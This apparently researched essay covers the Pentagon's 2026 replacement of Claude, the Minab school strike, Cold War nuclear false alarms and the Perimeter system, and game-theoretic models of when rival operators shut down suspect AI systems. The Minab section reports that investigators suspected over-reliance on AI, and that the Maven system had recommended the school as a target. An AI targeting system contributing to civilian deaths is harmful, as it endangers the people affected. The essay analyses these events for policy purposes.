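In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Although the Pentagon was calling Anthropic's Claude an unacceptable risk, the order allowed exceptions for critical work "where no viable alternative exists". Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that these exceptions could extend past the 180-day deadline.

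Hegseth's six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August, and Davies' 180 days moved it to 2 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reported that a second memo, dated 2 April, restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September.

| Date in 2026 | Progress in replacing Claude |
|---|---|
| 17 March | Pentagon's AI chief expects to need more than a month just to start the change in Iran operations |
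| 8 June | Tests of OpenAI, Google and xAI models under way for classified systems |
| Mid-June | Pentagon says at least two-thirds of its AI work has moved |
| 10 September | About 90% of the classified work has moved, and all of the Maven work moved "months ago" |
| Early October | BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools |

The March estimate appears in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), and the June tests in Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The September figures come from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, quoted in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported the end of the process, about seven months after the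 first order.

Civilian agencies moved much faster. According to the court's order, the government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it on 3 March, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of that week. The difference suggests that Claude was more deeply embedded in military work, but paperwork also took up some of the seven months. The Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May, according to Breaking Defense. Contractors also had to find out which of their suppliers' products relied on Claude. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says that installing a different model takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer.

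Maven's users moved to OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael told reporters that the users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Both men had reason to describe the change as a success, since Michael had argued for removing Anthropic and Palantir sells Maven. Neither account measures how quickly or accurately staff worked before and after the change.

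Even if they are right, the case shows only that the Pentagon could replace one model with another of similar ability. Maven kept running, and so did Claude until its replacements were ready. A commander who feared that all large language models shared a dangerous fault would have no replacement for Claude, and might not be willing to leave it running for months.

The change was also easier because the supplier cooperated. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Anthropic offered to keep providing its models at nominal cost for as long as the transition took. Anthropic could not have forced a faster stop anyway. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the military's systems.

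The Pentagon's decision to stop depending on one provider should make the next replacement easier. The weapons manufacturer Lockheed Martin, which already used several providers, expected "minimal impacts" from the ban because no part of its work depended on a single provider, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. A California court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another law on 25 September, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Earlier, the Washington court had been reluctant to manage how the military obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the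 Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A court that takes this view seems unlikely to order a wartime stand-down against a commander's wishes.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but officials involved in it told Bloomberg they blamed outdated satellite images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*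 (EconoTimes, 2026).

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His lack of knowledge fits the court's finding that Anthropic cannot see the military's requests to the model. David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes a human made the final decision. But human approval offers limited protection if the person approving a target relies on the same old images as the software and has little time to check them.

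The Pentagon kept Maven running after a strike in which government investigators suspected that AI had played a part. In the following weeks the military was still processing about 1,000 potential targets a day, and by early April the directive making Maven a permanent programme was public. The government did remove Claude, but because of a dispute over contract terms.

Fear of losing speed in the middle of a war may explain this, but there are other possible reasons. Commanders did not have the inquiry's findings in the first weeks, and Trump publicly blamed Iran for the strike. The suspected causes also went well beyond the software. If the images were out of date, an analyst working by hand could have made the same mistake, although a larger staff might have caught it. The staff cuts had affected the office responsible for protecting civilians, among others.

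The US military could have addressed the suspected fault without standing down all of Maven. If an analyst spent 15 minutes checking that the images of each target were recent, 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or about 32 analysts working one eight-hour shift each. That is a small number for the US military, though it would have to find people with the right training. The losses from standing down all of Maven therefore cannot by themselves explain a decision to change nothing.

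### Military systems that commanders have held back

Armed forces do suspend equipment after errors and accidents. The US military grounded its entire Osprey fleet for three months after a crash off Japan killed eight people in November 2023. The Navy had used Ospreys to carry supplies to aircraft carriers, and it was able to switch to older Greyhound planes because it had not yet retired them all.

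The Patriot errors led to a different response. In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software, an approach designed for heavy missile attacks. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. The Army could consider this after the invasion, when crews would not have to learn a new way of working while intercepting Iraqi missiles.

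These cases show that states can stand down military systems, but each time, circumstances kept the penalty low. The Navy had another aircraft, and the Pentagon had other language models to replace Claude. The Patriot review came after the heaviest fighting. A state that stood down a targeting system in the middle of a war, with no substitute and an enemy still using its own, would take a much greater risk.

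Commanders also need to know which system has failed. After the Osprey crash, nobody doubted which aircraft to ground, but almost eight months after Minab, people still disagreed about whether the software, the images or the staff were to blame, while Maven remained in use.

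## Nuclear systems designed to be hard to stand down

Some nuclear-armed states have deliberately given up part of their ability to delay or stop a nuclear launch. They feared that an enemy's first strike would destroy their missiles or kill their leaders before they could retaliate. The United States prepared to fire its missiles before the enemy's could land, which leaves a president only minutes to decide. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could send launch orders after the country's leaders were dead.

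### The minutes before impact

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads land. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, according to the US Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). Satellites detect the heat of the missile's engine shortly after launch. American officers then look for confirmation from radars, which track the missile itself and so are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as a heat sensor. The main long-range radars of the Cold War gave about 15 minutes of warning, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012), a collection of declassified documents.

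The table uses those figures to estimate how long a president would have. It allows six minutes for officers to assess the warning, about as long as they needed in a false alarm in November 1979, and four minutes to send the order and get the missiles out of their silos.

| Step | Minutes used | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy launches its missiles | 0 | 30 |
| Satellites detect them and radars confirm | 15 | 15 |
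| Officers assess the warning | 6 | 9 |
| Crews receive the order and launch | 4 | 5 |

That leaves about five minutes for the president to wake up, listen and decide. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, put the time at three to seven minutes, according to a memoir by his former aide Robert Gates. A president who acted on the satellite data alone would have more time, but would lose the check that radar provides.

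A missile from a submarine near the coast leaves even less time. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon called Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, to report a launch off Oregon. Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). A radar had in fact picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

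The Soviet Union had less warning than the United States because it had no radars close to American launch sites. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, argues that launch on warning was therefore never the main Soviet plan. After an alarm, Soviet leaders could issue a preliminary command, which connected the launch system but fired nothing. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to retaliate. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by Podvig, had called launch on warning the main Soviet option. The 2025 paper draws on more evidence about Soviet planning, but Podvig cautions that the record is still incomplete.

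The United States and the Soviet Union took some nuclear forces off alert in 1991, but in 2012 the United States and Russia each still had about 1,000 warheads ready to launch on about 15 minutes' warning (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2012). Since 2020, Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed a nuclear response to reliable data on a missile launch. Podvig thinks this provision may be partly an attempt to keep potential attackers uncertain.

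### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

American officers often had to judge whether a warning was real. Between January 1979 and June 1980, they held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. Hart and Goldwater report that four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers. None of the four was an attack or reached the final level, which includes the president.

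On 9 November 1979, a computer test put a simulated attack by more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the live warning display at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation of the incident. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed that the satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The officers in the threat assessment conference dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes.

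By then, ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, though the president was not aboard. Accounts differ on whether the alarm reached the nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any increased alert for nuclear forces.

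The next serious alarm began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. The screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles, then 200. In under two minutes, the command sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Six minutes after the first false figure, the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen later showed 220 that had supposedly already landed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, explains that a faulty NORAD minicomputer was putting 2s into messages that should have contained only zeros. NORAD's screen received its data by another route and showed nothing wrong.

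Duty officers suspected an error from the start because the satellites and radars had detected nothing. NORAD confirmed that there was no threat, but Hart and Goldwater found that the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off anyway because its crew were still following the procedure the conference had started. The alarm lasted about half an hour. It recurred on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, and bomber crews started their engines again.

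The false alarm that woke Brzezinski probably happened in June 1980. In Gates' account, Odom called Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980, which better fits the hour and the size of the reported attack.

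The best-known Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a computer reported that a satellite had detected several missiles leaving the United States. The warning went automatically to higher command posts. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the satellite centre, reported that the alarm was false. He had found no sign of a launch in the satellite's images, reasoned that the United States would not start a war with so few missiles, and knew that the new warning system was unreliable. Investigators reportedly concluded that its software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

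Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig thinks this exaggerates the danger, because senior officers would probably have recognised the error themselves. Even if they had believed the warning, they would probably have done no more than issue the preliminary command. Hart and Goldwater likewise concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. The political scientist Scott Sagan, however, argues that officers might have reacted more strongly if the American alarms had coincided with a serious political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

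### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union developed Perimeter because a strike on Moscow might kill everyone with the authority to retaliate. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) described the system based on interviews with people who had designed and operated it. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest military body, would switch it on by sending a message to a radio station in a bunker. The message contained part of the codes needed to unlock the country's missiles, a part the bunker did not hold in peacetime.

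Sensors for ground shock, radiation and air pressure would then check for signs of nuclear explosions. Equipment would also check whether the bunker had lost contact with the General Staff. If the connection still worked, the country's commanders were presumably alive and could decide for themselves.

If sensors had registered explosions and the connection was dead, the decision passed to the duty crew. An account on Daily Kos (2009) describes three or four officers in a concrete globe deep underground, who had the authority to retaliate if all three conditions on a checklist were met: the system was on, contact was lost, and there was evidence of a nuclear strike.

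The final step used command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. They would fly over the missile fields and broadcast launch orders for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could receive the orders and launch without their crews acting, so the system would still work if an attack had cut every cable and killed the officers who would normally relay the orders.

The Soviet military tested this on 13 November 1984. The radio station near Moscow sent an order to a command rocket at a test site in southern Russia. The rocket flew within range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a long-range missile there, which launched towards Kamchatka in the far east. American intelligence tracked both launches but at first took them for an ordinary test. Perimeter went on duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012).

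### The dispute over how automatic it was

Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter, said that people in the bunker would make the final decision. The journalist David Hoffman similarly wrote in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system but built one that kept a few officers in control of the last step.

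All three accounts therefore include people in the bunker, and they differ mostly on how much those people could decide. An officer who must launch once three conditions are met adds little judgement, but one who may refuse because something looks wrong could prevent a disaster, as Petrov is said to have done. Podvig writes that nobody outside the system knows how much freedom the officers had.

The evidence about the fully automatic version is better. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* explains that, under the original plan, leaders could activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack. The command rockets would then launch by themselves unless leaders sent an order to stop within a set time. The designers wanted to guarantee retaliation while letting leaders cancel it after a false alarm. Soviet officials rejected the plan partly because they might be unable to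 stop the process once it began. Podvig also cites Soviet documents showing that the system never operated in automatic mode.

Even with officers in the bunker, Perimeter removed a safeguard because its rockets sent orders directly to the missiles, bypassing the crews who could catch a mistaken order. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about 30 Soviet command centres a false order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one obeyed, because staff at the others recognised the mistake. The order was not for a launch, so the case shows only that local officers sometimes catch errors from above.

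### Giving up options to deter an attack

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why a state might want to limit its own choices. Suppose an attacker destroys most of a country's cities and threatens the rest. Retaliation would not bring anyone back and might provoke a second strike, so the surviving leaders could decide against it. An attacker who expects this has less reason to fear retaliation. If the country has already made retaliation unavoidable, the attacker must expect it. The same reasoning applies in the game of chicken, where if one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

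Such a commitment works only if the other side knows about it and believes that nobody can undo it. In a 1960 book, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined the extreme case of a computer that would destroy the Earth if the United States were attacked, and that nobody could stop. The excerpt reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014) uses the idea to illustrate what was wrong with the belief that any nuclear war must be automatic and total.

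Perimeter fits Schelling's argument poorly because the Soviet Union kept it secret. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from a line in the film *Dr. Strangelove* that makes the same objection. Soviet officials discussed telling the United States whenever they activated the automatic mode, presumably to discourage an attack on their leaders, but they dropped both the idea and the mode.

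Yarynich gave a different explanation in an interview for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009). He said Perimeter could restrain Soviet leaders who might otherwise launch too soon. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that the country would still retaliate if the warning proved true.

A simple calculation shows how this could reduce the danger. Let p be the probability that a warning is real, V the loss from waiting if it is real, and C the loss from launching if it is false. Launching early is the better choice only if:

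p × V > (1 − p) × C

or equivalently, if p is greater than C / (V + C). If a leader considers the two losses equal, a warning that is more than 50% likely to be real justifies a launch. If Perimeter cuts the loss from waiting to a ninth of C, the leader should wait unless the warning is more than 90% likely to be real.

The benefit depends on how much pressure to launch leaders were under without Perimeter. Podvig argues that Soviet leaders never felt they had to use their missiles or lose them. One Soviet document estimated that only 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. However, surviving missiles are useless if nobody can order them to launch, and Perimeter protected the ability to send that order. It also added a danger. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly rose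 in a crisis, which is when leaders would switch the system on.

### Handing over the power to stop

Schelling's argument concerns a state that gives up its choice, but the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter in a form that delegated the choice to someone else. The United States had similar arrangements from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. Blair reported that American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

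| Arrangement | Who can still prevent a launch |
|---|---|
| Launch on warning | National leaders, for a few minutes |
| American delegation to commanders | Commanders cut off from national leaders |
| Perimeter as deployed | Officers in the bunker |
| Perimeter as first planned | Leaders, if their order to stop arrives in time |
| Kahn's imaginary machine | Nobody |

Delegating the launch decision to an officer is a weaker commitment than automating it, because the officer may refuse to launch. The chance of refusal also makes delegation safer, provided the officer has enough information to recognise a mistake. A crew in a sealed bunker that has lost contact with Moscow would know much less than the Americans who dismissed the alarms of 1979 and 1980. Those officers could compare NORAD's figures with data straight from the satellites.

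Governments have since applied this distinction to AI. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in Lima on 16 November 2024. Their statement includes no way to check that either country complies. It also leaves both free to use AI in the warning systems a president would rely on, and it does not commit them to stand down any military AI already in service.

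## Deciding whether the choice is a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or chicken

An operator that suspects its AI system is dangerous needs to know how its best choice depends on its rival's. Public debate often assumes the answer. Axios, for example, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which any laboratory that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits an assurance game equally well, because it leaves out what a laboratory would do if its rivals had already slowed. In a prisoner's dilemma it would carry on anyway, so a promise to stop is unreliable unless somebody can punish a company that breaks it. In an assurance game it would stop too, and the companies mainly need confidence in one another.

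Past behaviour doesn't settle which game the laboratories are in. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, called on all laboratories to pause training of their most powerful models for six months, but none did. Felstead explains that none could be confident the others would follow, which is how cooperation fails in an assurance game. But in a prisoner's dilemma, no laboratory would have paused even if it had been confident that the others would.

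### A model with two operators

A simple model shows what separates the games. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Two operators each have a suspect system in use and decide at the same time whether to run it or stop it. Four quantities determine what they get:

- b is what an operator earns from running its system, whatever the rival does.
- a is the extra gain from being the only one running.
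- d is the extra loss from being the only one stopped.
- h is the expected harm that each running system does to each operator (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size).

Here b is the absolute loss from stopping and d is the competitive penalty. The table shows one operator's payoffs, and the rival's are symmetric.

| | Rival stops | Rival runs |
|---|---|---|
| Operator stops | 0 | −d − h |
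| Operator runs | a + b − h | b − 2h |

If the rival stops, the operator does better by running as long as a + b − h is above zero, so as long as h is below a + b. If the rival runs, the operator compares b − 2h with −d − h, and does better by running as long as h is below b + d. Both operators prefer stopping together to running together once h is above b/2. These three comparisons give the ranges:

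| Expected harm h | Situation |
|---|---|
| Below b/2 | Both run, and both prefer that to stopping together |
| From b/2 to b plus the smaller of a and d | Prisoner's dilemma |
| From there to b plus the larger of a and d | Assurance game if d is larger, chicken if a is larger |
| Above that | Each should stop whatever the other does |

An assurance game or chicken can arise only if a and d differ. a and d would be equal if all the stopped company's customers moved to the running one and were worth the same to both. In that case, as h rose, the prisoner's dilemma would turn directly into a case where each company should stop whatever the other does.

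The stopped operator's loss, d, can be larger than its rival's gain, a. For example, a company might go bankrupt because its customers scattered among many providers, or a country might lose a war. The gain is larger than the loss when the operator still running can raise its prices while the stopped one gets by with a good fallback model.

### The same operators in three games

In all three examples, b is 4. With a = 2, d = 6 and h = 4, the operators are in a prisoner's dilemma:

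| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival stops | Rival runs |
|---|---|---|
| Operator stops | 0 | −10 |
| Operator runs | 2 | −4 |

Running is better in both columns. Both operators therefore run and lose 4 each, although they would have lost nothing by stopping together.

If h doubles to 8 and nothing else changes, they are in an assurance game:

| Assurance game | Rival stops | Rival runs |
|---|---|---|
| Operator stops | 0 | −14 |
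| Operator runs | −2 | −12 |

An operator now prefers to stop if its rival stops, because running alone would do it more harm than good, but it still prefers to run if its rival runs. Stopping together and running together are both equilibria, and the operators can get stuck in the worse one.

With h still at 8, swapping the other two values so that a = 6 and d = 2 produces chicken:

| Chicken | Rival stops | Rival runs |
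|---|---|---|
| Operator stops | 0 | −10 |
| Operator runs | 2 | −12 |

Each operator wants the other to be the one that stops. Like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel, an operator that visibly makes itself unable to stop can force its rival to do so. If they have no way to settle who stops, the remaining equilibrium is for each to stop with 50% probability. Both then keep running a quarter of the time, which is the worst outcome for both.

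Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, credits Wu and colleagues with a 1990 model in which the same three games occupy different payoff ranges. In practice, an operator will struggle to tell which range it is in. If the possible loss is 80, a 5% chance of it makes the expected loss, h, equal to 4, and a 10% chance makes it 8. Two security teams could easily disagree by that much after reading the same evidence, and one would then conclude that the operator faces a prisoner's dilemma and the other that it faces an assurance game.

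### How likely the rival must be to stop

Let p be the probability that the rival stops. In the assurance example, an operator's expected value is −14 × (1 − p) if it stops and −2 × p − 12 × (1 − p) if it runs. Stopping is better when 4p > 2, which means the rival is more than 50% likely to stop.

For any values of the four quantities, stopping is better when:

h > b + p × a + (1 − p) × d

The left side is the harm an operator avoids by switching off its own system. The right side is what it gives up, which is its ordinary earnings plus a if the rival stops or d if the rival runs. In the assurance example, the required probability falls to 25% if h is 9 and rises to 75% if h is 7.

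In chicken, confidence that the rival will stop has the opposite effect. With the values above, stopping is the better choice only if the rival is less than 50% likely to stop. Reassuring a rival that you will stop would therefore encourage it to keep its systems running.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) derived a general condition of this kind for companies deciding whether to develop AI with enough care. Their reasoning applies equally to a shutdown. They list five factors that make cooperation more likely, each with a counterpart here: high trust (p); low exposure, which is the loss from cooperating alone (mainly d); low advantage, which is the gain from not returning a rival's cooperation (mainly a); a large benefit from cooperating together; and serious damage if nobody cooperates. They also note that more trust can reduce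 cooperation in games like chicken.

Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem more broadly than a prisoner's dilemma. Earlier definitions required that each side gain by defecting whatever the others did. Theirs requires only that each side gain by defecting given what it expects the others to do, so it includes an assurance game between companies that distrust each other.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, is an assurance game. They call it a trust dilemma, and other writers call it a stag hunt or coordination game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if the chance that its rival will do the same is above one-ninth, or about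 11%.

They add that the choice would still be an assurance game if states only mildly preferred joint restraint, but each state would need more confidence that others would hold back. If joint restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the required probability would rise to 50%.

Another example in the same paper implies a much higher figure. In it, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and that China is 20% likely to build one if the United States does not. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, so it builds. On those assumptions, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

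The answers differ because the payoffs differ. In the table, holding back lowers a state's payoff by only 1 if its rival races, while racing lowers it by 8 if the rival holds back. In the example with China, holding back raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 100% if China builds.

### When one running system can do all the damage

So far, each running system has added its own harm. Suppose instead that one system does the full damage h and a second adds nothing. If both run, each side gets b − h instead of b − 2h, and the other payoffs stay the same.

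If the rival keeps running its system, the operator gets b − h by running and −d − h by stopping. Stopping alone therefore lowers the operator's payoff by b + d without reducing the harm, so the game cannot be chicken. It is a prisoner's dilemma when h is between b and a + b, and an assurance game when h is above a + b.

Under this assumption, the chicken example becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The assurance example stays an assurance game, but an operator now does better by stopping only if its rival is more than 83% likely to stop, up from 50%, because stopping alone prevents no harm.

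Which assumption is better depends on the danger. If two systems each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that can happen only once, the chance that it happens is 19%, so the second system adds almost as much danger as the first. If both have the same fault and would fail in the same circumstances, the second may add none. Even without a shared fault, one operator's shutdown doesn't reduce the total harm from misuse if criminals who lose access to one model switch to the other.

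Models of races to build new AI tend to assume that one dangerous system is enough. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider two countries developing AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks. Each chooses a normal pace or a faster, riskier one. Arriving first is worth A and arriving second is worth B. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance x, below 50%, of arriving first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if:

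(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Otherwise it is an assurance game, unless the two sides are exactly equal. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of the extra 80 by 20 percentage points, which is worth 16, so it will accelerate if c is below 16, even if its rival does not. In the two-operator model, this is the case where b is zero, a and d are both 16, and one running system causes all the damage.

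Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic, partly because it would require the cautious country to be more likely to arrive first. They acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one. If deployed systems each do their own harm, chicken is possible when the operator that keeps its system running gains more than the operator that switches its system off loses.

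*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Under that assumption, the race becomes an assurance game once the chance of disaster passes a threshold, which depends only on how bad disaster is compared with how good winning is. The threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if disaster is nine times as bad.

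The essay points out that the cost of losing to a rival doesn't affect this threshold. The same is true of d in the two-operator model when one system does all the damage. But a higher d means an operator must be more confident that its rival will stop before it stops too. In the assurance example, raising d from 6 to 20 raises the required probability from 83% to 92%. Fear of losing can therefore keep both sides running their systems even when both would stop if they trusted each other.

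*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines a moratorium on developing superintelligence. It expresses the cost of losing control as a multiple of the value of winning safely, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of disaster. For equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, its formulas imply that both race if the cost is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each should pause even if its rival races.

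That last result is consistent with the finding that stopping alone is never worthwhile when one system can do all the damage, because a state that pauses in this model can still win the race safely. Its pause resembles a slower and more careful programme. An operator that switches off a deployed system has no similar chance of displacing its rival's dangerous system with a safe one, so the argument for pausing alone applies poorly to a shutdown.

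Roussel and colleagues also allow for unequal states. If the leader would win 90% of the time when both made the same choice, the leader pauses and the laggard races when the harm from losing control is between about 1.0 and 3.7. Each would do so whatever its rival did, so although the outcome looks like chicken, neither side could change it by committing first.

Operators with identical payoffs can end up in the same position if they disagree about the danger. If a = 2, d = 6 and each system adds its own harm, an operator that estimates h at 4 will keep its system running whatever the other does, while one that estimates h at 12 will switch its system off.

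### Whether stopping is a dominated strategy

In a prisoner's dilemma, continuing is better than stopping whatever the rival does, whereas in an assurance game or chicken the better choice depends on what the rival does. Dasdan argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma if each developer gains by continuing whatever the others do and if all would be better off with joint restraint. In the two-operator model, both conditions hold only when h is between b/2 and b plus the smaller of a and d.

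Some opponents of a pause make the stronger claim that pausing is a dominated strategy even for a state that takes the danger very seriously. They argue that the first state to build superintelligence could end the contest for good, and that nobody could tell a secret project from ordinary research until it was too late. The prize for being first affects payoffs, and pausing can be dominated if that prize outweighs the expected harm. Secrecy affects beliefs by lowering p, which may make pausing unwise. It cannot make pausing dominated, because a dominated option is worse even when the rival is certain to pause.

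A state that cannot estimate p could instead choose the option with the smaller maximum regret, meaning the most it could lose by guessing its rival's choice wrongly. This rule can favour either stopping or racing, depending on how the harm compares with the prize, although opponents of a pause say it favours racing. In the assurance example, the maximum regret is 2 for both options. If h is 9 instead, stopping has a maximum regret of 1 and running has 3, so the rule favours stopping. If h is 7, it favours running.

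Much of the disagreement is about that comparison. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the writer Hunter Ash, who says deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". By the essay's own formula, that would be right only if the harm from disaster were no greater than the benefit of winning. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts the value of the prize and argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish actor. *Why AGI is not like climate change*, an essay on a personal website, says the dilemma lasts only as long as both sides believe they can race and win. New evidence about the danger could therefore change which game they are playing, even if the technology stayed the same.

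Companies' stated intentions are weak evidence of which game they are in. Anthropic has said it is willing to join a verified pause, as one would expect from a company in an assurance game, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma has reason to say the same, since it gains if its rivals stop. The suspension of Fable 5 also reveals little about what rivals would do in a more serious case, since Anthropic itself called the flaw minor.

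### Deployment before anyone knows whether a system is safe

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) comes closer to deployed systems. In its model, two companies decide whether to release an AI system now or test it privately and perhaps release it later. A company that releases first wins a larger share of the market. Release also reveals whether the system is safe, while private tests can give the wrong answer. The two systems' risks are related, so each company learns something about its own system from the other's release.

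When the risk is fairly low, both companies may release too early, even though they would earn more in total by waiting. Sometimes releasing early is the only equilibrium, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In other cases waiting is also an equilibrium, but the companies release early because each fears missing out, as in an assurance game.

At higher risk, a company may hold back to let its rival find out whether the technology is safe. Fewer companies then release early than would maximize their combined profits. At very high risk, neither company releases early, whether they compete or cooperate.

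The model assumes that a company can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe system after the first period, when everyone knows it is unsafe. An operator with only early signs of a fault faces a harder choice. If its rival's system may have the same fault, it also has a reason to wait for the rival to investigate first. The two-operator model leaves this out because neither operator learns from the other.

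Choi and colleagues also assume that a company bears only part of the harm its system does to society. The size of that part can change which game the companies are in. Suppose each running system causes expected harm of 80, with a = 2, b = 4 and d = 6 as before, and law and reputation make each of the two companies bear the same fraction of it. If each bears 10%, h is 8 and they are in an assurance game. If each bears 5%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If each bears 2%, h is 1.6 and both companies would rather run together than stop together, although the public might strongly prefer that they stop.

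Making companies pay for all the harm is not necessarily the best remedy, because the public also benefits from their products. In the model, a single company has the right incentive if the share of the harm it pays for equals its profit as a share of the total benefit to itself and its customers. If customers gain three times as much as the company earns, it should pay for a quarter of the harm. With two companies, setting liability this way is not enough, because each may still release early to get ahead of the other.

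### Repeated decisions

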